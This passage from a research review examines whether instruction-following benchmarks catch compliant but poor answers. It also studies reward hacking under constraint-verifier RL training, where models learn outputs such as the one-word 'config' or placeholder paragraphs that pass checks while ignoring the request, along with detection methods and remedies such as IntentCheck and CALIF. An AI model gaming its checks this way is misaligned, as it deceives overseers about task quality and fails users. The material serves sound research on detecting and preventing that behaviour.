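The rival answer also meets the limit, so the judge doesn't compare a short answer with an unrestricted one. The answer under test can't be longer than its rival, so a judge's preference for length can only count against it. This makes the comparison fairer than a rating for depth, although the judge still isn't shown the limit.

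The table gives results for six models. The last column is the win rate among answers within the limit. Because answers over the limit can't win, this equals the overall win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
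| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

A different model leads each column. Llama 3 8B keeps to the limit most often, Llama 3 70B wins most often overall, and GPT-4o wins most often when it complies. A benchmark that checked only the word limit would rank Llama 3 8B first, although that model wins least often.

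The win rate alone doesn't show why a model loses, because an excellent answer one word over the limit counts the same as an irrelevant one. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large have almost the same win rate, but GPT-4 Turbo lost mainly by exceeding the length limit, while Mistral Large lost mainly to better answers. The last column separates these cases, but it has the selection problem described above. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit especially often when it was more than 200 words, so its compliant answers come disproportionately from prompts that call for short replies.

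An answer can also lose without being poor, because the rival answers came from three of the strongest models of early 2024. The share of compliant answers that lose is therefore not an estimate of the share that are compliant but poor.

In the paper's training experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 70B on pairs of better and worse answers, then repeated the training with length limits added to the prompts. In the added examples, an answer over the limit became the worse one, regardless of quality. The model trained without limits exceeded them 65.8% of the time and won 4.6% of comparisons, while the model trained with limits exceeded them 7.1% of the time and won 13.6%. The win rate tripled, but dividing again by the compliance rate shows that it rose only from about 13.5% to 14.6% among compliant answers. Nearly all of the gain came from keeping to the limit. The quality of the compliant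 answers apparently didn't suffer, although the two figures cover different sets of prompts.

### Weighted composites

The last design takes a weighted sum of the two scores. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Vibe Checker*) uses it to study what programmers want from a model. Ordinary coding benchmarks run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code produces the right results. But users also care how the code is written. If a user asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop, a version that calls itself instead can pass every unit test and still ignore the instruction.

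The researchers started with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that checks the style of Python code, and added rules for text outside the code. They reduced the list to 30 instructions, such as a maximum line length or a maximum number of branches in a function, and wrote a verifier for each. They added five of these instructions to each of 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 contest problems. The tasks already had unit tests, so the researchers could check both correctness and compliance with code instead of a judge.

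Their composite score uses a weight α between 0 and 1:

composite = α × IF + (1 − α) × Func

IF is the share of answers that follow a single added instruction, and Func is the share of the original problems, without added instructions, that the model solves on its first attempt. Zhong and colleagues compared a combination of the two scores with human preferences, using ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its coding section had collected more than 800,000 votes. Across 31 models, the combination matched the ratings better than either score alone.

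On the practical tasks, a 40% weight on instruction following gave the highest Pearson correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores, and a 70% weight gave the highest Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings. Instruction following alone predicted people's ranking better than unit tests did, by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation. On the contest problems, unit tests alone did better.

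A best-fitting mixture can never do worse than either of its parts, since a weight of 0 or 1 reproduces one of them. The advantage is still meaningful because the researchers report a clear margin on both sets of tasks and with both kinds of correlation. But the weights don't show how much people care about each quality. If the models' compliance scores were closer together than their test scores, compliance would need a larger weight to have the same influence on the composite. The votes also concern whatever the website's visitors asked for, not the 30 instructions.

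The composite has a more basic weakness as a measure of compliant but poor answers, because a high score for either compliance or answer quality can make up for a low score on the other. With equal weights, Models A and B both score 75, and so would a model that always complied but gave good answers only half the time. A composite can also hide a trade-off. On the practical tasks, models followed 3 to 4.5 percentage points more instructions when they received them one at a time, but their code worked less often. With five instructions given this way, the share of working solutions fell by 9.3% of its original value, compared with less than 6% when the instructions arrived together.

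The two parts of the composite come from different answers, because Func uses the problems without added instructions. For Claude 4 Opus on the practical tasks, IF is 88.8% and Func is 51.1%, so a weight of 0.4 on IF gives a composite of 66.1, which isn't a percentage of any single set of answers.

Zhong and colleagues also ran unit tests on the code written under the added instructions, to see whether the instructions made it less reliable. The bounds from the beginning of this section therefore apply to those results. The table shows these bounds for Claude 4 Opus when it received all the instructions at once.

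| | One instruction | Five instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every instruction | 88.8% | 46.8% |
| Passes the unit tests | 51.5% | 52.1% |
| Does both | 40.3% to 51.5% | 0% to 46.8% |
| Follows the instructions but fails the tests | 37.3% to 48.5% | 0% to 46.8% |

With one instruction, the averages show that at least 37% of the solutions obeyed the instruction but didn't work. With five, the averages leave open whether anywhere from none to all of the compliant solutions worked. Counting the solutions that pass both checks would give the exact figure without further tests.

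## How often current models give compliant but poor answers

Compliant but poor answers can be counted as a share of all answers or as a share of the answers that passed the constraint checks. The second measure is more useful for interpreting an IFBench score. Researchers have counted such answers in science and mathematics, where they can check responses against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, they have mostly published average quality ratings, which don't show how many compliant answers were poor.

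Researchers have counted compliant but poor answers in science and mathematics, where they can check responses against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, they have mostly published average quality ratings, which don't show how often a compliant answer is poor.

### Frontier models on IFBench

In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues published the most recent comparison, which covers frontier models. Each model answered IFBench's requests with and without the constraints, and LLM judges rated the answers.

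Every model in the comparison earned high ratings when it was given only the request. Ratings fell when the researchers added the constraints, and they fell most for the models with the highest constraint scores. Yoon and colleagues observe that models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions tend to have high constraint scores but produce low-quality answers, and they cite NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek's report on V4.

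These results don't show how many passing answers are poor, because average quality could have fallen through small losses on every answer or large losses on a few. The trend also has only one data point per model, however many prompts each model answered. It is still good evidence that the most compliant models lose quality under constraints.

How closely compliance tracks quality may also vary by model. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that constraint accuracy tracked a judge's ratings more closely for Tülu 3 70B than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 72B or a Gemini model.

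### Counts from science questions

SciMIF, the science benchmark from August 2026, comes closer to measuring how often models give compliant but poor answers. Shen and colleagues tested six models on 2,527 questions and sorted each response by whether it was correct and whether it followed every constraint. Fewer than 30% of each model's responses were both correct and compliant. For several models, more than 30% of responses were compliant but incorrect.

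For those models, fewer than 30 in every 100 responses were compliant and correct, and more than 30 were compliant but incorrect, so more than half of the compliant responses were incorrect.

The paper's other statistics allow a closer estimate. Shen and colleagues report how often each model followed all its constraints in each discipline, which gives the overall compliance rate C. Their appendix also lists the Jaccard coefficient J and the phi coefficient φ for each model. If Q is the share of correct responses and B the share that are both correct and compliant, then:

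J = B ÷ (C + Q − B)

φ = (B − C × Q) ÷ √(C × (1 − C) × Q × (1 − Q))

Given C, J and φ, the two equations have only one solution for Q and B. For GPT-5.2, C is 65.5%, J is 0.3585 and φ is 0.1178, so Q is about 37% and B is about 27%. Subtracting B from C shows that about 38% of its responses were compliant but incorrect. The table gives the results for all six models.

| Model | Compliant and correct | Compliant but incorrect | Incorrect, among all responses | Incorrect, among compliant responses | φ |
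|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 38% | 63% | 59% | 0.12 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 21% | 32% | 61% | 61% | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 27% | 61% | 53% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 25% | 63% | 52% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 24% | 33% | 61% | 58% | 0.07 |
| InternVL3.5 14B | 17% | 36% | 74% | 68% | 0.15 |

The estimates agree with the paper's statements about the 30% mark. But the estimated share of correct responses that broke a constraint is 9% to 18%, compared with about 20% in the paper's text, so the estimates could be off by a few points. An error of that size would matter most for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose compliant responses split almost evenly between right and wrong.

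GPT-5.2 complied more often than the other models, so it had the largest share of responses that were compliant but incorrect, as well as the largest share that were compliant and correct. Among compliant responses alone, InternVL3.5 14B had the highest proportion of incorrect answers.

Passing the constraint checks was almost unrelated to correctness for Grok 4 Fast, since 61% of its responses were wrong whether or not they complied. The relationship was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with about 48% of compliant responses correct, compared with 28% of noncompliant ones. The association between compliance and correctness was weak for every model, though it was statistically significant for all except Grok 4 Fast.

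These percentages apply to difficult questions, many of which test specialist knowledge. In 100 of them, the model has to identify a place from an image and give its address in a set order. A program can confirm that the address is in the right order even if it belongs to the wrong town. A single model also judges whether answers are correct, and it may sometimes reject a valid answer that differs from the reference, especially where the question asks for a series of steps. None of the six models tested is among the newest, and newer ones would probably answer more of the science questions correctly.

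### The opposite pattern in SciIF

Su and colleagues found the reverse on SciIF's 334 science problems, where all the models were correct much more often than they were compliant. Strong models got more than 80% of the answers right, but the best full-compliance rate on the 274 problems with several constraints was only 29.6%. They write that compliant answers were "typically correct".

They describe this relationship in words and give no count, but the averages put limits on it. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of problems right and meets every constraint on 29.6% of the full set. At most 20% of its answers can be compliant but wrong, because only 20% are wrong, and at least 50.4% must be correct but non-compliant.

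Both benchmarks tested GPT-5.2, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. SciMIF's questions were harder for GPT-5.2, while SciIF's constraints were harder for it to satisfy. It met every constraint on 55.2% of SciIF problems with two constraints, 29.9% with three, 14.6% with four and 5.9% with five.

Compliant but poor answers should also be rarer when meeting the constraints is part of doing the task well. One SciIF constraint requires the model to name the approximation it uses, say when that approximation is valid and describe what goes wrong outside that range. The evidence must refer to the problem's own symbols and values, and two LLM judges must both accept it when fixed rules can't settle the matter. An answer that meets all these requirements already contains a good part of the scientific work. IFBench's limit on repeated words requires no such work, which is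 why "config" could pass.

### Mathematics

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined IFEval-style constraints with mathematics problems that have known answers. Its benchmark, MathIF, has 420 prompts, with equal numbers containing one, two and three constraints. The problems range from primary-school word problems to competition questions. The researchers tested 23 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and used programs to check whether the responses met the constraints.

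The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the possible share of all answers that are compliant but incorrect, given what the paper reports.

| Model | All constraints met | Correct without constraints | Correct with constraints | Compliant but incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% | 0% to 35.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 0% to 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% | 0% to 41.4% |
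| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.9% | 41.0% | 32.1% | 13.9% to 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% | 11.1% to 22.1% |

The ranges for the last two models start above zero because Fu and colleagues sorted those models' answers by correctness and compliance, as Shen and colleagues did, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B. More than half of the four models' compliant answers were wrong.

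Answers that were both correct and compliant were also rarer than answers that were correct but broke a constraint. Fu and colleagues conclude that models often sacrifice one aim for the other, but the same pattern can appear without a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B got 63.6% of the constrained problems wrong. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, about 63.6% of its compliant answers would be wrong, outnumbering the correct ones. The same reasoning applies to the two smallest models, which got less than a third of the problems right.

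Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B is the exception. It answered 51.9% of the constrained problems correctly, but more than half of its compliant answers were wrong, which points to a slight trade-off between compliance and correctness. However, it complied on only 57 of the 420 prompts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The models MathIF tested are from 2025 and small by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how frontier models now perform on the same problems.

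### Code

*IFEvalCode* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has two sets of tests for each programming problem. One set checks whether the code works, and the other checks whether it follows instructions about style, variable names or the algorithm to use, for example. The benchmark has 810 problems in eight programming languages, each in an English and a Chinese version. The annotators removed problems that half of a group of strong models could solve.

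On the English version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct code for 38.5% of the problems and followed the instructions on 22.6%. These averages are consistent with all of the compliant programs being correct or all of them being broken. Correctness was higher than compliance for most models, including all but a few of the larger ones, so their averages can't show that any compliant programs were broken.

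The results for Shell, a language for giving commands to an operating system, are more informative because compliance was often higher than correctness. GPT-4.1 followed the instructions on 52 of the 100 Shell problems but solved only 40, so at least 12 of those 52 programs, or 23%, didn't work. Qwen3 14B followed the instructions on 53 problems but solved only 18, so at least 35 of those programs, or 66%, didn't work.

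These minimums don't carry over to other languages. On the C++ problems, GPT-4.1 solved 27% and followed the instructions on only 6%, so at most 6% of its programs were compliant but broken. Few answers of any quality comply with demanding instructions. In Zhong and colleagues' test, which used a single, easier instruction, Claude 4 Opus complied far more often, and at least 37% of its programs were compliant but broken.

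### Why compliant answers turn out poor

Models get difficult questions wrong with or without constraints, which seems to explain most of the errors in science and mathematics. In SciMIF, GPT-5.2 was wrong almost as often on the questions where it complied with the constraints (about 59%) as on all questions (about 63%).

MathIF allows a more direct comparison because the models were given the same problems with and without constraints. Qwen3 14B got 28.6% wrong without constraints and 35.7% with them, so the first error rate was about 80% of the second. For all 23 models, the error rate without constraints was more than 60% of the rate with them.

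Adding constraints still lowered correctness for 21 of the 23 models, by as much as 23 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B. For the four models that Fu and colleagues broke down by problem set, the relative loss was larger on primary-school word problems than on competition problems, so the harm is not limited to questions that a model can barely answer. In a similar comparison by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 397B were generally more accurate on the original science questions than on the constrained versions.

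In the science and mathematics benchmarks, the constraints rarely rule out a correct answer, so they explain few of the failures. Every SciIF problem comes with a reference solution that is correct and compliant. Shen and colleagues checked that the original answers to their questions remained valid, and Fu and colleagues looked for contradictions between the constraints and the problems.

Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples of IFBench for direct conflicts, but a constraint can make an answer worse without making it impossible. This makes the trend across frontier models harder to interpret. Suppose a constraint lowers the best possible rating from 9 to 6, and two models sometimes ignore it but always write the best answer possible with or without it. A model that obeys the constraint 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9, or 6.6. A model that obeys it 40% of the time averages 7.8.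 The more compliant model loses more quality even though neither model neglects the request.

The remaining explanation is that some models prioritise the constraint and neglect the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply of five numbers is hard to explain otherwise, but one example can't show how much of the overall trend comes from this behaviour.

To increase the attention a model gives to the constraint, Fu and colleagues let it reason about a mathematics problem, then added the word "Wait" and repeated the constraint just before the final answer. This raised the share of prompts on which Qwen3 32B met all its constraints from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. This fits the idea that a model pays less attention to the task when it pays more to the constraint.

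The results for Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B suggest a different cause: the interruption itself may have disrupted the model's reasoning. Its correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, while its average share of constraints met rose only from 32.3% to 33.1%. Part of Qwen3 32B's loss may have the same cause.

Yoon and colleagues' control best separates the effects of constraints from the difficulty of the questions on open-ended requests. All their models did well without the constraints, so difficulty can't explain the drop when they were added. Their design doesn't show whether a fuller answer was possible under each constraint. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' rewriting experiment tests this, but only for small models and two simple bans.

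No study has combined the two methods on frontier models. Such a study would have each model answer the request alone, answer it with the constraint, and then rewrite its first answer to obey the constraint. A poor first answer would suggest that the question is difficult. If the first answer was good but the rewrite was poor, the constraint would be the more likely cause, although the model might also be bad at rewriting. If only the second answer was poor, the model could have given a good answer that obeyed the constraint but didn't.

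### Ordinary chat requests

The share of passing answers that fail the request is unknown for everyday requests, such as advice, explanations and recipes, because none of these studies reports it. The 52% to 68% in the SciMIF table is a share of passing answers, but it describes scientific errors on hard questions. It does not show that more than half of the passing answers behind an IFBench score of 80% are useless.

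Yoon and colleagues' experiment produces nearly everything needed to count compliant but poor answers, but it lacks a cutoff for poor answers that has been checked against human judgment. If a model passed 240 of IFBench's 300 prompts and 24 of those answers were poor, 10% of its compliant answers would be poor, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Even that figure would apply only to IFBench's constraints, which are deliberately difficult. A user who asks for an explanation in under 200 words leaves the model far more freedom than one who forbids repeating any word. Estimating how often ordinary users get compliant but poor answers would require a sample of the constraints they actually set, including the many that no program can check.

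## What happens when constraint checks become training rewards

IF-RLVR, which trains models with rewards from constraint verifiers, can greatly raise constraint scores. In several experiments, it also led models to neglect the request, because an empty answer that passes the checks gets as much reward as a good one. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means increasing the reward without getting better at what it was meant to measure.

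### How IF-RLVR works

Pyatkin and colleagues made their training prompts by taking requests from a public dataset and adding one or more constraints to each. A list of known conflicts kept contradictory constraints apart. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, usually 8 or 16.
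2. Verifiers check each answer against each constraint.
3. Each answer receives a reward, such as the share of constraints it meets.
4. The training algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

If a prompt has n constraints, and v(i) is 1 when the answer meets constraint i and 0 when it doesn't, then:

reward = (v(1) + v(2) + … + v(n)) ÷ n

The fourth step usually uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. For example, a user might ask who built the first artificial ice rink and require an answer of fewer than 487 words with no commas. The table shows four possible answers, whose average reward is 0.625.

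| Answer | Constraints met | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short, without commas | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| "Banana" | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | +0.375 |
| Correct and short, with one comma | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Correct, 600 words long, with commas | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | −0.625 |

The algorithm encourages "Banana" as strongly as the correct answer in the first row, and it discourages the other two correct answers. A model that has already learned to chat would rarely write "Banana", and training can only reinforce answers that the model produces. But milder shortcuts, such as leaving out half of an explanation, are common enough at the start of training that it can reinforce them.

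The reward can also favour poor answers over good ones. Suppose each sentence a model writes has an independent 10% chance of containing a forbidden comma. A ten-sentence explanation then passes about 35% of the time (0.9^10), while a single sentence passes 90% of the time. Although the verifier doesn't check length, shorter answers get a higher average reward, so training pushes the model towards them. A minimum-length constraint pushes it towards longer answers, which it can easily produce by repeating a phrase.

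Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the answer, then:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The left side is the log-probability of the answer given everything the user asked for. On the right, the first term is high when the answer meets the constraints, and the verifier's reward stands in for it. The second term is high when the answer is a plausible reply to the request alone, and the reward omits it. The last term is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

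Most versions of the method include an indirect safeguard. They subtract a penalty, β × KL, where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty's strength. Since the starting model's responses usually address the request, keeping the trained model close to it also preserves some answer quality.

### Early signs in Tülu 3

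*Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, already described the problem. The researchers used about 15,000 prompts with IFEval's types of constraint and about as many mathematics problems. An answer earned a reward of 10 if it passed and 0 if it didn't. In separate runs on the constraint prompts, they tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.1.

With β at 0.01, the model learned to satisfy the verifier but, according to the report, "does not output meaningful content". Most of the published samples with β at 0.1 are sensible attempts. In one that isn't, the user asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs separated by asterisks. The model wrote "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to 5, and gave no length.

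The researchers dealt with this by keeping the penalty fairly strong and testing the model regularly so they could pick a version from before the end of training. Their final 8-billion-parameter model improved from 81.1% to 82.4% on IFEval and from 33.5% to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected comparison of open-ended answers. Some runs reached 84.8% on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. Light training on constraints therefore improved constraint-following only slightly, with no visible harm to open-ended answers.

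### Results of heavier training

Pyatkin and colleagues started with the same Tülu 3 model from before RLVR and trained it much harder on constraints alone. The table compares the results. The run in the last row also used a reward model, one of the remedies described below.

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Released model, with light RLVR | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
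| IF-RLVR | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| IF-RLVR with a reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

IF-RLVR raised the IFEval score by 11.1 points and the IFBench score by 19.1, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell by more than a third. AlpacaEval consists mostly of ordinary requests without the kind of constraints that IFEval and IFBench check, so answers also got worse on prompts unlike the training data. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, which suggests that it lost little knowledge but gave worse answers to open-ended requests.

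With the constraints removed from the benchmark requests, GPT-4.1 also rated the model's answers from before the training higher than those from after it. The researchers' example of this over-optimization is the flower-shop answer that only repeats keywords.

Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment on five configurations: Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and Tülu 3 8B. They used 95,373 of the training prompts released with IFBench. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in all five configurations, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

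In many cases, the answers also became shorter. The average answer from Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Constraints on individual words, such as a limit on repeating them, led to the largest gains in compliance, the largest losses in quality, and a marked drop in length. This fits the explanation that models learn to leave out material that might break a rule.

The one-word answer "config" comes from this experiment. Before the training, the model had passed the same check with a useful explanation, so its IFBench result on the prompt didn't change.

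GPT-5.6 Sol rated the answers without seeing the constraints, so it may have marked some down just for being short or oddly written. ComplexBench provides a separate check. Its Utility questions test whether a response does the basic task and gets its facts right, and its Format questions are the closest to the constraints used in training.

| Model | Utility, before | Utility, after IF-RLVR | Format, before | Format, after IF-RLVR |
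|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 51.1% | 40.9% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, reasoning | 54.9% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.3% | 52.6% | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 63.3% | 62.6% | 57.7% | 63.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 58.9% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 55.4% |

Utility fell in all five configurations, by 6.3 points on average, while Format rose in four and did not change in the fifth. A developer who tracked only Format would have missed the drop in Utility. On three benchmarks that use lists of requirements (ComplexBench, FollowBench and part of AdvancedIF), IF-RLVR improved only 14 of 45 scores.

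The damage was much smaller for Qwen3 4B with reasoning, the strongest of the five configurations before training. It lost less than a point of Utility and passed more AdvancedIF tasks than before. Larger reasoning models may therefore be harmed less by this training, but five configurations of up to eight billion parameters are too few to establish a trend.

Some evidence also comes from released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the one saved after RLVR met more constraints but wrote lower-quality answers than the one saved before. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning covered other tasks as well, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause.

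### Counting shortcuts with trap prompts

Quality ratings don't show which shortcuts a model has learned. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses trap prompts to detect them directly. These prompts give a model an easy way to exploit the verifier. One asks for the title of a blog post in double angle brackets and gives `<<title>>` as an example of the format. A model can satisfy a simple verifier by copying the example.

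The researchers look for four kinds of shortcut:

- copying a format marker, such as "title" or "[name]", without replacing it
- filling a list with dummy entries
- reaching a required count by repeating a letter or word
- copying section markers without writing the sections

A program searches each answer for the patterns that apply to its prompt. The Macro Hack Rate (MHR) is then:

MHR = (number of trap prompts whose answer matches at least one pattern) ÷ (number of trap prompts)

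The training reward doesn't use the trap prompts, so training can't reward the model for avoiding detection. However, the MHR covers only these patterns. "config" matches none of them, so a model could have a low MHR and still give many thin answers. The prompts are also designed to provoke shortcuts, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. Qwen2.5 7B had an MHR of 25.6% before any of this training.

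When Guo and colleagues trained that model with programs as the only source of reward, its MHR rose to a peak of 65.74%. For one prompt in their experiments, the model had to classify a restaurant review as positive or negative, replying in capitals with at least two italicized passages and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". It answered, "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY". This answer meets all three constraints but doesn't classify the review.

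Their remedy, IntentCheck, has an LLM judge decide whether each answer fulfils the request. The paper's introduction credits it with reducing the MHR from 14.53% to 7.60%, but the paper's own chart shows that these are the rates for Qwen2.5 32B before and after the whole training method. They don't compare training with and without IntentCheck. The chart does provide that comparison for the 7B model:

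| Version of Qwen2.5 7B | MHR | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.6% | 72.6% |
| Trained without IntentCheck | 27.6% | 90.0% |
| Trained with IntentCheck | 5.5% | 83.7% |

This is stronger evidence for IntentCheck than the figures in the introduction, because the rate with it is a fifth of the rate without it. A developer using IFEval alone would choose the version without IntentCheck, which scores more than six points higher. The 27.6% is for a single saved version of the model, whereas the 65.74% is the worst point in a longer run, so how much hacking a developer finds depends heavily on when training stops.

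### Rewards that take account of the request

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy, because it needs no new component. Yoon and colleagues tried seven values of β with Qwen3 1.7B. At 0.05, the penalty kept answer quality at its original 3.98 but prevented nearly all of the learning, with constraint satisfaction rising only from 22.2% to 23.0%. Guo and colleagues found that a weaker penalty of 0.005 left the MHR high. The other remedies change the reward itself.

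**A reward-model threshold.** Pyatkin and colleagues had a reward model, which has learned people's preferences, score every answer that earned something from the verifiers. If V is the verifiers' reward and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 was about the average score the reward model gave. This change recovered 10.3 of the 12.2 points lost on AlpacaEval 2 under IF-RLVR, but it kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. The size of the bonus may explain why so little of the IFBench gain remained. Crossing the threshold adds 1.5 to the reward, so if V is the share of constraints met, a well-liked answer that meets one constraint in five receives 1.2, and a disliked answer that meets all five receives only 0.5. Training also requires a second model, here with eight billion parameters,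 to score the answers.

**A required intent check.** IntentCheck makes the request a condition of receiving any reward:

reward = 1 if the answer passes every constraint check and the intent check, otherwise 0

The judge receives the instruction without the constraints that programs can verify, and it must reject an answer that only partly fulfils the request. Guo and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B as the judge, running it on eight processors and training a 7B model on eight more. Training for 600 steps took about 35 hours. A 7B judge also reduced shortcuts, but the trained model's average score on 12 general benchmarks fell by 2.25 points, whereas it rose by 0.23 with the 32B judge.

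The IntentCheck paper criticises the reward-model approach for trading constraint satisfaction against general ability, but its own method also involves a trade-off. The version with IntentCheck scored 6.3 points lower on IFEval than the version without it. On FollowBench, the 7B model's overall average rose, but its hard satisfaction rate on content constraints fell from 57.6% to 48.8%.

Adding a judge isn't enough if the judge checks only constraints. *VerIF* (2025) combines programs with an LLM that judges whether an answer meets all the constraints a program can't check. This reward covers the user's request only as far as those constraints describe it. Experiments by Guo and colleagues support this concern, since their models still had a high MHR when an LLM checked criteria such as style and coherence but no judge checked the intent.

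**A judge bonus.** Yoon and colleagues tested a milder reward. If r is the share of constraints met, s is an LLM judge's rating and τ is that judge's average rating on the training data, then:

reward = r + 0.1 if r > 0 and s > τ, otherwise r

The bonus is small, but GRPO compares answers within a group. When all the answers to a prompt meet the constraints, their rewards differ only in the bonus, so the bonus determines which ones the algorithm reinforces.

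**A likelihood interval.** The same researchers propose Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following (CALIF), which needs no judge. It uses the starting model to estimate how natural an answer is as a reply to the request alone. For an answer y with T tokens:

ℓ(y) = (1 ÷ T) × (sum over all tokens of log p(token | request, earlier tokens))

For Qwen3 1.7B, this average log-probability fell from −1.50 before training to −5.91 after IF-RLVR, which is a drop from about 22% to 0.3% per token. The starting model would hardly ever have given such answers to the request.

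An obvious next step is to reward a high likelihood directly, but this created a new shortcut. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the model's answers grew to 1,677 tokens of largely repetitive text, with an average quality of 1.91. CALIF therefore rewards answers within an interval. Before training, the starting model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The likelihood of the constrained answer sets the lower limit, ℓ0, and the likelihood of the unconstrained answer sets the upper limit, ℓ1. If ℓ0 is no greater than ℓ1, the reward is:

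- r if ℓ(y) < ℓ0
- r + 0.1 if ℓ0 ≤ ℓ(y) ≤ ℓ1 and r > 0
- 0 in all other cases

An answer below the interval keeps its reward for meeting constraints but gets no bonus, because it may not address the request. An answer above the interval gets no reward at all, because it is suspiciously predictable. The table shows what each part contributes for Qwen3 1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) | Length in tokens |
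|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model went back to very short answers. Without the upper limit, its answers became longer and somewhat worse. Only the two limits together improved both compliance and quality.

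CALIF takes little extra computation. The starting model is normally already in memory for the KL penalty, and scoring an answer takes at most one extra pass through it, with no new text to generate. But the likelihood of an answer doesn't measure whether it is true. If the starting model assigns high probability to the false claim that Thomas Edison built the first ice rink, an answer that repeats the claim can fall inside the interval.

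The remedies treat the same answers differently, as the table below shows for a prompt with two constraints. I assume that the reward model, the judge and the likelihood interval all correctly identify the poor answer.

| Answer | IF-RLVR | Reward-model threshold | Intent check | Judge bonus or CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, meets both constraints | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Poor, meets both constraints | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
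| Good, meets one constraint | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Good, meets neither constraint | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Every remedy ranks the good compliant answer above the poor one, but the remedies differ in how they rank a poor answer that meets both constraints against a good answer that meets only one. The reward-model threshold ranks the good answer higher, the judge bonus and CALIF rank the compliant one higher, and the intent check gives neither any reward.

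Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with two versions of the judge bonus, one where the starting model judged its own answers and one where the larger Qwen3 30B judged them.

| Model and reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, own judge | 28.1% | 4.64 |
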